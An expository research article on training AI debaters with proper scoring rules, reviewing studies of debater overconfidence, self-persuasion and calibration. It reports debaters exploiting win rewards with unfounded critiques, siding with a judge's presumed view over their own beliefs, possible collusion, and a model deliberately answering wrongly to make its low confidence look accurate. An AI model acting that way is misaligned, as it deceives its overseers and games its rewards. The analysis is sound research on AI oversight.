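# Rewarding AI debaters for accurate stated confidence instead of for winning

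## Debate training and proper scoring rules

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two models, the debaters, argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge's verdict determines each debater's reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Usually a debater earns its reward when the judge sides with it. An alternative is to ask each debater for the probability that its side is right and reward it for the accuracy of that number, using what forecasters call a proper scoring rule. The two rewards give a debater quite different reasons to argue well.

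### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports, but Alice had a reason to mention them because the problem hurt Bob's answer.

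The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and ran one small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater defended the correct digit, the other defended a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar was counted as winning if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The debaters were search procedures with full access to the judge, so the test provides evidence about the game itself but doesn't show whether training would find the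 honest strategy.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but chose a zero-sum reward instead. There is no prior definition of honesty on which to base a shared reward, so the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Debate depends on each debater having an incentive to find and expose faults in the other's case. A reward for accurate confidence could weaken that incentive, as could any reward that lets both debaters do well at once.

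*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Google DeepMind training run that used the standard reward. A single model was trained to play two roles on mathematics problems: a generator that writes a solution and a critic that responds to it. A smaller, fixed model judged each exchange eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so a six-to-two split for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards add up to one rather than zero, which makes no difference to the incentives. The graded verdict still rewards debaters for winning votes, but it may discourage risky tactics. Irving and colleagues point out that under an all-or-nothing verdict, a debater who is behind has reason to try anything that might change the result, including misleading statements.

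Here, a win reward is any reward that depends only on how far the judge sided with the debater. Trained debaters have learned to exploit such rewards, for instance with harsh and unfounded critiques, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

### Assigned and chosen sides

In the original proposal, the debaters choose what to argue for and may agree. Experimenters have often assigned the sides instead, for decent reasons. If a designated liar keeps losing to a designated truth-teller, honesty is the better strategy, and assigning sides to human debaters guarantees that somebody argues for the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, randomly assigned two answers to debaters who had read a story that the judge had not. Judges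 reached 84% accuracy, against 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to Kenton and colleagues, two earlier projects that trained language models to debate also gave a debater the incorrect answer with 50% probability.

Suppose a debater is rewarded for winning and is assigned an answer that it thinks has a 10% chance of being correct. Its expected reward is the probability that the judge will pick that answer, regardless of its own estimate. The debater can raise this probability by hiding flaws and misleading the judge. Training therefore pushes it to make the best case it can for an answer it thinks is probably false, and only the opponent and the judge can counter this.

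Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that lying requires disbelief, and that a debater arguing for the wrong answer may sincerely believe it. They took a model's belief to be the stance it gave most often over five runs of a question, and discarded questions on which any model changed its stance when the question was paraphrased. That left 145 of 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. Throughout the debate literature, a language model's "belief" means roughly this kind of stable disposition to give a particular answer, measured imperfectly.

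Debaters who can choose their sides are not forced to argue against their beliefs, but they may still do so. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as inclined to the view opposite the models' own, the models frequently chose to defend the judge's presumed view. Without such a description, they rarely switched. These models had received no debate training, and rewarding them for winning would presumably strengthen this tendency, since they would learn to choose whichever side was likely to win. In the same experiments, the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This mildly supports the claim that lying is harder, although the questions had no correct answers to check against.

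The reward can also commit a debater to one side when the instructions leave the choice open. One prompt that Kenton and colleagues tried told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to attack only material flaws. Yet the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution, so a critic that confirmed a correct solution and persuaded the judge would have received almost no reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid this by letting the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer and by allowing both participants to win or lose together. However, they tested judging and did not train debaters.

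Another solution is to have debaters state their confidence, so that a debater can argue for its assigned side and separately report that the side is probably wrong. It is hard to design a reward that gives the debater an incentive to report this honestly.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule assigns a number to a reported probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that dishonest weather forecasters could not exploit.

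Write q for the reported probability and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two standard examples, written as rewards, are:

- Brier score: −(q − y)²
- log score: log q if the event happens, log(1 − q) if it does not

(Authors differ over signs and scale. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat them as rewards and sum the Brier score over both outcomes, which doubles it. None of this affects which report is best.)

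A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports 0.7 receives a Brier reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not. Her expected reward is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, the rewards become −0.01 and −0.81, and her expected reward falls to 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25. In general, if she believes p and reports q, her expected reward is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The first term does not depend on her report, and the second is zero only when q equals p. She therefore maximizes her expected reward by reporting her true belief, and any misreport lowers it by the square of the difference between q and p.

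The table extends the calculation to other reports and rewards, with the belief fixed at 0.7. The log scores use natural logarithms. The linear rule gives q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. In the last column, the event is that the judge sides with the debater, who receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Reported probability | Brier | Log | Linear | Win reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
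| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The linear rule is improper because a forecaster does best by claiming certainty, even though the rule gives a higher score for putting more probability on what happens. Under both the Brier and log scores, a forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The two differ mainly in how they treat extreme errors, with a maximum penalty of 1 under the Brier score and no maximum under the log score.

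A reward for winning gives a debater no reason to state one confidence over another, because a debater with a 70% chance of winning has an expected reward of 0.70 whether it states 0.5 or 1.0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the same criticism of the usual way of training models to reason, which rewards a correct answer whether the model knew it or guessed. The problem can be worse in a debate, where a reward for winning encourages overstatement if the judge reads the stated confidence and finds confident debaters more convincing.

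Some existing debate rewards resemble scoring rules but don't reward debaters for accurate stated confidence. Michael and colleagues used the log score for both judges and debaters. The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round, which encouraged the judge to report honestly. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. The debater reported no probability of its own and could raise its score only by persuading the judge, so this was a reward for winning on a logarithmic scale.

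A strictly proper scoring rule rewards both calibration and what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the claims to which a calibrated debater gives 80% turn out true. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If debaters are assigned the correct side half the time, one that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives the judge no information about which side is correct. Its average Brier reward is −0.25. A debater that says 90% or 10%, and whose claims turn out true at those rates, is equally well calibrated but averages −0.09 because its forecasts are sharper.

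### The function G

Let G(p) be the expected score, under a given scoring rule, of a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports it honestly. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p); for the log score, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Both curves are convex (bowl-shaped), with their lowest point at p = 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery, extending earlier results by McCarthy and Savage, proved that, apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex G, and strictly proper when G has no straight stretches.

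The construction is geometric. Draw the curve G and, at the reported probability q, the line that touches it there. The height of that line at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

where G′ is the slope. A forecaster who believes p but reports q expects the height of the same line at p. Since a bowl-shaped curve lies above all its tangent lines, that height cannot exceed G(p), which the honest report earns. With the Brier score, the line touching the curve at 0.9 has height −0.25 at 0.7, while the curve itself is at −0.21. These are the figures from the earlier calculation.

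The shape of G also gives a forecaster a reason to prefer a predictable world. If she is honest, she expects a score of −0.25 from a coin toss and a better score, about −0.05, from an event with probability 0.95 or 0.05.

This preference is harmless in weather forecasting because the forecaster cannot affect the weather. The classical theory of proper scoring rules likewise assumes that the outcome does not depend on the forecaster. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study predictions that can affect their own outcomes, as when a newspaper's forecast of a bank run prompts readers to withdraw their money. They prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which the highest-scoring report is inaccurate, even though an accurate one exists. A debater's arguments cannot change whether an answer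 to a mathematics problem is correct, but they can change the judge's decision, so the classical assumption fails for a debater scored on the verdict.

### The choices in a design

"Reward debaters for accurate confidence" therefore describes a family of designs. At least five choices separate its members.

A debater could report the probability that its side is true or the probability that it will win. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other debater had overstated it. This approach relies on the opponent to check exaggeration and uses no scoring rule.

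Confidence stated before the first speech reflects only what the debater knew on its own, while confidence stated at the end can also take account of the opponent's case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each of three speeches. These ratings can be compared over time, and they show considerable overconfidence.

The models in that experiment placed their bets privately, a choice intended to remove the motive for bluffing. However, this also prevents the judge from using the information. If the judge can see the report, it becomes part of the argument, and the forecast itself may change the verdict.

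A debater's stated confidence can be scored against a known correct answer or against the judge's verdict, and this choice can override the wording of the question. Suppose a debater gives its answer a 20% chance of being correct and a 60% chance of convincing the judge. If it is asked for the probability that the answer is correct but scored on the verdict, it expects a Brier reward of −0.40 for saying 20% and −0.24 for saying 60%, so training will favour saying 60%. Scoring against the correct answer avoids this problem but requires known answers, and debate is meant for questions that lack them.

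**Whether a payment for winning remains.** Confidence scoring can replace the win reward or sit beside it, in a sum such as

reward = λ × (win reward) + (score of the stated confidence)

where λ sets the weight on winning. Damani and colleagues use a sum of this form for a single model answering questions, with a payment for correctness in place of the payment for winning. At λ = 0 a debater earns nothing from victory as such. Two debaters who put 0.9 and 0.1 on their opposing sides would each receive −0.01 if the first side proved right, and neither would have gained anything at the other's expense.

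## What debaters report, and how accurate it is before training

A debater's stated confidence could be the probability that its side is correct, the probability that it will win, or its forecast of the final probability the judge will assign to its side. These numbers can differ widely, and experimenters have used "confidence" for more than one of them.

### Three probabilities

Suppose a debater has to argue that a long proof contains an error. It has found the error and is 95% sure of it, but the explanation turns on a technical condition that the judge may not understand. The debater thinks there is a 40% chance that the judge will follow the explanation and end up 90% confident in the debater's side. Otherwise the judge will end up at 35%. The judge then picks whichever side it thinks more likely. The debater's honest reports are:

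- "My side is true": 0.95
- "I will win": 0.40
- "The judge will end at probability v": 0.57

The last figure, 0.57, is the average of the judge's two possible final probabilities, 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.35. The judge never ends at 0.57, but if the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the judge's final probability, the debater does best by forecasting the average. The debater will probably lose, but the average still slightly favors it because the judge would favor it strongly in one case and oppose it only mildly in the other. If the judge instead picked a side at random, with probability equal to its final confidence, the debater's chance of winning would also be 0.57.

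The useful number for a supervisor who wants to know whether the proof is sound is 0.95. The other two depend as much on the judge as on the proof, and judges make mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges who had heard a debate were still overconfident, especially when they claimed more than 80% confidence. Their average Brier penalty was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have received for always answering 50%. A debater that predicted these judges perfectly would have reproduced their overconfidence.

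Whether the debater chose its side also matters. A debater that picks the likelier of two answers should never give its own answer less than 50%. If the experimenter assigns sides at random, a debater's honest confidence in its side should average 50%, and many of its reports should be well below that. A model that has only explained why its own answer is right may have had little practice at giving such low numbers.

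### When debaters report, and who sees it

An experimenter can ask a debater to state its confidence as a number before it knows its side, after it has prepared its case, after each speech, or at the end. A debater that reports later can take more of the opponent's case into account, but it has also spent longer arguing for one side.

A forecaster who updates correctly cannot expect its confidence to rise over a debate. If it expected to be at 80% by the end, it should already be at 80%. Its confidence will go up or down in single debates, but the changes should average zero over many debates. An average increase is therefore a sign of error, even if nobody knows who deserved to win.

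An experimenter can also show confidence reports only to the other debater, which can help when both want the right answer. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had pairs of models answer questions, read each other's reasoning and confidence, and revise their answers. Lin and Hooi first corrected the confidence scores with a formula fitted to separate questions. When GPT-4o-mini debated a Llama model on multiple-choice exam questions, the final answer was correct 78.3% of the time without confidence scores and 83.1% with them. These models were free to change their answers and had no reason to bluff, so the result may not carry over to debaters rewarded for winning.

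### Confidence in winning

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* provides the most direct measurements of debaters' confidence. It covers 60 three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions, such as whether governments should regulate private space activity instead of running their own. After each speech, the models bet privately, but only on whether they would win, and none of the motions had a known correct answer.

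The average bet was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which each side wrote before seeing the other's case. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. Since every debate has one winner, accurate bets would have averaged 50% throughout. Nine of the ten models became significantly more confident as the debate went on. QwQ-32B, for example, went from 79% to 93%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at about 65%.

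In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident that they would win. The paper calls this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong. Two forecasters with different information can reasonably favour opposite outcomes, and each debater had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's. The average confidence is harder to justify, because half the debaters must lose whatever each of them knows.

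In the cross-model debates, a model's high confidence might have reflected an estimate that it was stronger than its opponent. To remove this justification, the experimenters had models debate copies of themselves and told them in the prompt that the opponent was equally capable. They then tried two variations.

| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
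|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

When the prompt gave the models the correct number, they mostly reported it, though this shows only that they can repeat what they are told. Even then, their average bet rose by seven points during the debate.

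The effect of making the bets public is unclear. The paper compares the public bets with those of copies that had not been told their odds, and finds almost no difference. But the public-condition prompt in its appendix also includes the statement that the models have exactly a 50% chance of winning. If the experimenters used that prompt, the right comparison is with the third row, and making the bets public raised the opening bets by more than 13 points.

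Some of the overconfidence might be strategic, since the bets were not probabilities elicited by a proper scoring rule. According to the instructions for a model that later analysed the bets, a winner received its own bet plus its opponent's, and a loser forfeited its bet. If receiving its own bet means getting the stake back, the best bet is zero. If it means gaining that amount, a debater with a better than even chance of winning should bet the maximum. One model, debating a copy of itself, reasoned that the copy would bet high and that it should therefore bet the maximum too. However, in debates between different models, the analysing model classified 94% of the bets as matching the confidence in the debaters' private explanations and only 3% as higher. If those explanations are reliable, strategy accounts for little of the overconfidence in those debates.

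The experiment can't show whether debaters were more likely to win when they bet more. A panel of six AI judges decided the debates between different models, but the panel was unanimous only 38.3% of the time and sided against the motion in 71.7% of debates. The experimenters did not trust these verdicts enough to use them in their main findings.

When the experimenters asked models debating their own copies to consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose by 3 percentage points over the debate instead of 11. The prompt helped somewhat, but the models were still much too confident, starting at 67% and ending at 70%. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better at this task.

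### Confidence in being right

In other experiments, models give the first kind of report by stating how likely their answers are to be correct. They usually choose their own answers, read each other's, and may switch. There is no separate judge to persuade.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Ministral model debating difficult math word problems reported an average confidence of 98.1% but was right only 14.4% of the time. Reporting 98.1% on every question would have earned it a Brier reward of about −0.82, compared with −0.12 for always reporting 14.4%.

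Lowering all the reported confidences would fix the average, but they are informative only if a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* found that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was small, and smaller after a debate than after models revised their answers alone. For a Qwen model on hard exam questions, the gap was 1.4 percentage points after debate and 4.2 after revising alone. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every member reported exactly the same confidence.

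*CRAwDAD* (2025) describes debates between two reasoning models on questions about cause and effect. Neither model ever reported confidence below 60%. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against criticism. When it gave in, it often became more confident in the opponent's answer than it had been in its own. The debates still corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer.

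In a more recent experiment, *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The copies played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each gave a verdict and a confidence, read the others' arguments, and answered again. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether the verdict was correct. Ji concludes that debate preserves the agents' confidence more than it aligns that confidence with correctness.

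The two correlations are not quite comparable, because a verdict is either right or wrong, and even an ideal forecaster's confidence correlates imperfectly with that. If a perfectly calibrated model were right 75% of the time and its confidence had a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation would be only about 0.23. Ji's other figures are better evidence. Verdicts with a stated confidence between 60% and 70% were right 62.9% of the time, while those at 90% or above were right about 58% of the time. A randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one with probability 0.54 in the first round and 0.61 in the second, where 0.5 is chance, so the exchange made confidence slightly more informative. These agents were more like a panel of judges than two debaters with opposing sides, and they were not rewarded for winning.

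A model's role in the debate may also affect how accurate its confidence is. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence using the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words as it wrote, rather than asking it for a number. In debates about how to score essays, the paper tested how well these probabilities could pick out seriously flawed reasoning. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance, they reached 0.80 for the model that built the initial case and 0.63 for the model that criticised it. If stated confidence behaves similarly, the critic's reports would be less useful than those of the model it criticises.

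### How a side changes a belief

Arguing for a position may change what a debater believes, though the discussion so far has treated that belief as fixed and considered only how well the debater reports it. People tend to convince themselves of the positions they argue for, and the best evidence for this comes from competitive debating.

In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random, and teams then had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate and again afterwards, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.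 Debaters also estimated the probability that the side for the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which separates confidence in the side from confidence in their own skill.

Before the debate, people arguing for the motion rated the facts that favoured it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than people arguing against it did. They also rated their side's chance of winning in the other rooms 5.9 points higher. After an hour of hearing both cases, the gaps were 5.1 and 7.9 points. The debaters had taken in the opposing case, since they could list more arguments for it than before. Some of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

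These effects are modest. A 7.2-point gap means each side moved by about 3.6 points if the two moved equally. On the same scale, the different language models' opening bets were 46 points apart, since each side gave itself about a 73% chance of winning and so left the other about 27%. However, those bets also reflected how the models rated their own skill.

The human experiment is particularly relevant because Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy with a proper scoring rule. A debater's chance of winning a cash prize was one minus the squared error of the report, so debaters did best by reporting what they believed. Their sincere beliefs were still overconfident, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. The larger prize may have reduced the gap in confidence about the other rooms from about 9 points to 5, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Adjudicators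 who answered the same questions without having a side won the prize with probability 0.69, against about 0.65 for debaters. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which guarantees a 0.75 chance of winning.

The effect seems to arise partly because debaters think of more arguments for their own side and don't allow for this. The experimenters estimate that lopsided lists of arguments explain 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence in the side. A language model that has just written several paragraphs for one side is in a similar position, because those paragraphs are part of the input for its next answer.

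Language models' stated beliefs can change during debates. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after they debated another model. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points from its initial position and Claude moved 19. But the other model was trying to persuade them, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of being on a side. A closer parallel to the human experiment would randomly assign sides to models and then ask them for the probability that each side is true.

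### What a scoring rule could correct

A scoring rule has a lot to correct in untrained debaters' stated confidence. A debater that always claims an 83% chance of winning and wins half the time averages a Brier reward of −0.36, and it could get −0.25 by always saying 50%. Training should produce that improvement easily, because the debater only has to state lower numbers. To do better than −0.25, the debater must learn which of its cases are strong, and the weak link between confidence and correctness suggests that this will be harder. There is some reason for optimism, because training on questions with known answers can improve calibration in models that answer alone.

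A different problem arises when a debater's belief shifts toward the side it is defending. Suppose a model would give an answer a 40% chance of being correct if nobody had asked it to defend that answer, but believes 47% after preparing its case. Under the Brier score, its best report is now 47%, and it would expect reporting 40% to worsen its score by 0.07², or about 0.005. Any scoring rule for reports depends only on the report and the outcome, so it gives the same score to a debater that sincerely believes 47% and one that believes 40% but reports 47%.

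If the experimenter knows the correct answers, training can still discourage the shift, since reports that are too high on average score worse. But the incentive is weak when the shift is small. A shift of seven points worsens the score by about 0.005 per question, and a shift of 3.6 points, like the human one, worsens it by about 0.001. Claiming 83% when the true rate is 50% worsens it by 0.11. Training would therefore remove gross overconfidence long before it had much effect on a slight bias towards the debater's own side.

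The bias might even help a debater win. In the human competitions, speakers who already agreed with their assigned side received slightly higher marks, although the evidence for this was weak. Carro and colleagues similarly found that models were more persuasive when they argued in line with their beliefs. If a debater still earns something for winning, training could favour debaters that convince themselves. Their reports would still match their beliefs, which is the kind of honesty the scoring rule rewards.

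Comparing reports across assignments would reveal more than scoring them separately. An experimenter can give the same question to copies of a model on opposite sides and to another copy with no side. If the copy defending an answer gives it a 47% chance of being right and the copy attacking it gives its own side 67%, the reports add up to 114%. The extra 14 points show that the assignment has affected the reports, though not whether the copies are exaggerating or have persuaded themselves. Asking for a probability before the model learns its side avoids both problems, but that report cannot include anything the model learns from the debate.

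## Scoring confidence against known answers

The most direct way to correct a debater's confidence is to train it on questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. The score then doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, so the judge's mistakes cannot affect it. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions on their own, without an opponent, but the procedure would be much the same for a debater.

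### One step of training

The experimenter starts with a labelled question, one that comes with its correct answer. The debater receives a side or picks an answer, writes its argument, and states a probability that its answer is correct. A program checks the answer against the label and computes a score. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In a common version of this, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model responds to the same question many times and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. Damani and colleagues generated 32 responses to each question. Their reward for a response was 1 if the answer was correct, minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

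reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose a model gives four responses to one question:

| Response | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 90% confident | 0.99 | +0.82 |
| Correct, 50% confident | 0.75 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, 50% confident | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | −0.81 | −0.98 |

The update makes both correct responses more likely, especially the confident one, and it discourages the confident error more than the hesitant one. On this question alone, the model would score highest by stating complete confidence in the right answer. It learns moderate confidence only because it is trained on many questions that look alike to it and gets some of them wrong.

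A debater with an assigned side cannot change whether that side is correct, so y is the same for all its responses to a question, and the reward for correctness cancels out when the algorithm compares them. Only the squared error would affect the update, so writing a good argument would improve the debater's score only if it helped the debater estimate the probability that its side is correct.

### Why the reward includes a payment for correctness

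Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, their expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct. They also prove that a model that reports its confidence honestly gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

The first part holds because the Brier score is proper and the reward for correctness does not depend on q. For the second part, if an honest model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward for correctness is p and its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). The expected total is therefore p², which rises with p.

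A model might have to choose between two answers to an open-ended question, one with a 0.7 chance of being correct and one with a 0.2 chance. If it gives the better answer and reports 0.7 confidence, it receives 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, for an expected reward of 0.49. Reporting 0.9 for the same answer lowers the expected reward to 0.45. Giving the worse answer and reporting 0.2 has an expected reward of only 0.04.

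If the model were not also rewarded for correctness, the better answer would have an expected reward of −0.21 and the worse one −0.16, so training would favor the worse one. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 would do even better, because it earns a perfect score of 0 every time.

The algebra in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) suggests treating the combined reward as the result of imaginary bets. The model can bet on its answer at every threshold t between 0 and 1, and it takes every bet up to its stated confidence. The bet at t adds 1 − t if the answer is correct and subtracts t if it is wrong. The model's reward is exactly twice its average result over all thresholds. A model that is 70% sure should take the bets up to 0.7 and refuse the others, which it does by honestly reporting 0.7. If it reported 0, it would refuse every bet and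 get no reward.

Debates often have only two possible answers, and in that case the pure Brier score has a milder fault: it gives a debater no reason to defend the answer it thinks is more likely. A debater that gives one answer a 0.7 chance expects a score of −0.21 whether it defends that answer and reports 0.7 or defends the other and reports 0.3. With the reward for correctness added, the expected score is 0.49 for defending the likelier answer and 0.09 for defending the other.

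### Results for models that answer alone

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had to answer with incomplete information. A separate run used 15,000 mathematics problems.

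Their main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The table gives accuracy followed by calibration error.

| Training and test questions | Before training | Trained for correctness only | Trained for correctness and confidence |
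|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward seems to have mattered more than the analysis. When the experimenters asked the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term still had an error of just 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

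A model can have a low calibration error and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's average Brier penalty on HotpotQA was 0.21. It was right 62.1% of the time, so stating 62% confidence in every answer would have given a penalty of about 0.24. The model trained only for correctness had a penalty of 0.37, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. The rest came from better discrimination. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69. A judge deciding which debater to believe needs better discrimination more than lower overall confidence.

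A model can also get a low calibration error by coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% of answers right, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it gave 85–100% confidence on every answer.

Results for other models are mixed. With the same reward, Damani and colleagues reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses an algebraically identical reward and reports better calibration, fewer confident errors and slightly higher accuracy.

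In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) independently repeated the mathematics training and tested it on a set that included competition problems. Calibration error for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.22, compared with 0.40 after training for correctness only. Accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.8%. It fell much more, from 59.5% to 52.1%, for a Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. According to the theorem, the best possible policy loses no accuracy, but training may not find that policy.

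### Answering wrongly on purpose

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model that answers wrongly so that its low confidence will be accurate. Damani and colleagues produced this behavior by taking a model that was already accurate on HotpotQA and training it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect.

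They also avoided this without rewarding correctness, by applying the Brier reward only to the model's written analysis and confidence, not to its reasoning or answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and calibration error was 0.08. A debate could separate rewards in the same way, with one for the text of the argument and another for the stated confidence.

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe when one reward trains everything. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

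- **Interpretability:** f rises with confidence and g falls.
- **Proper scoring:** an honest report has the highest expected reward.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward for an honest report rises with the probability of being correct.

Interpretability follows from proper scoring, and it makes best effort easier to check. The expected reward for an honest report has slope f − g, the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one. Interpretability means that this difference can only grow as confidence rises, so best effort holds if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero.

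Suppose a correct answer scores 1 before a Brier penalty with weight k. At stated confidence q, the reward is then f(q) = 1 − k(1 − q)² for a correct answer and g(q) = −kq² for a wrong one. At zero confidence, a correct answer scores 1 − k and a wrong one scores 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1.

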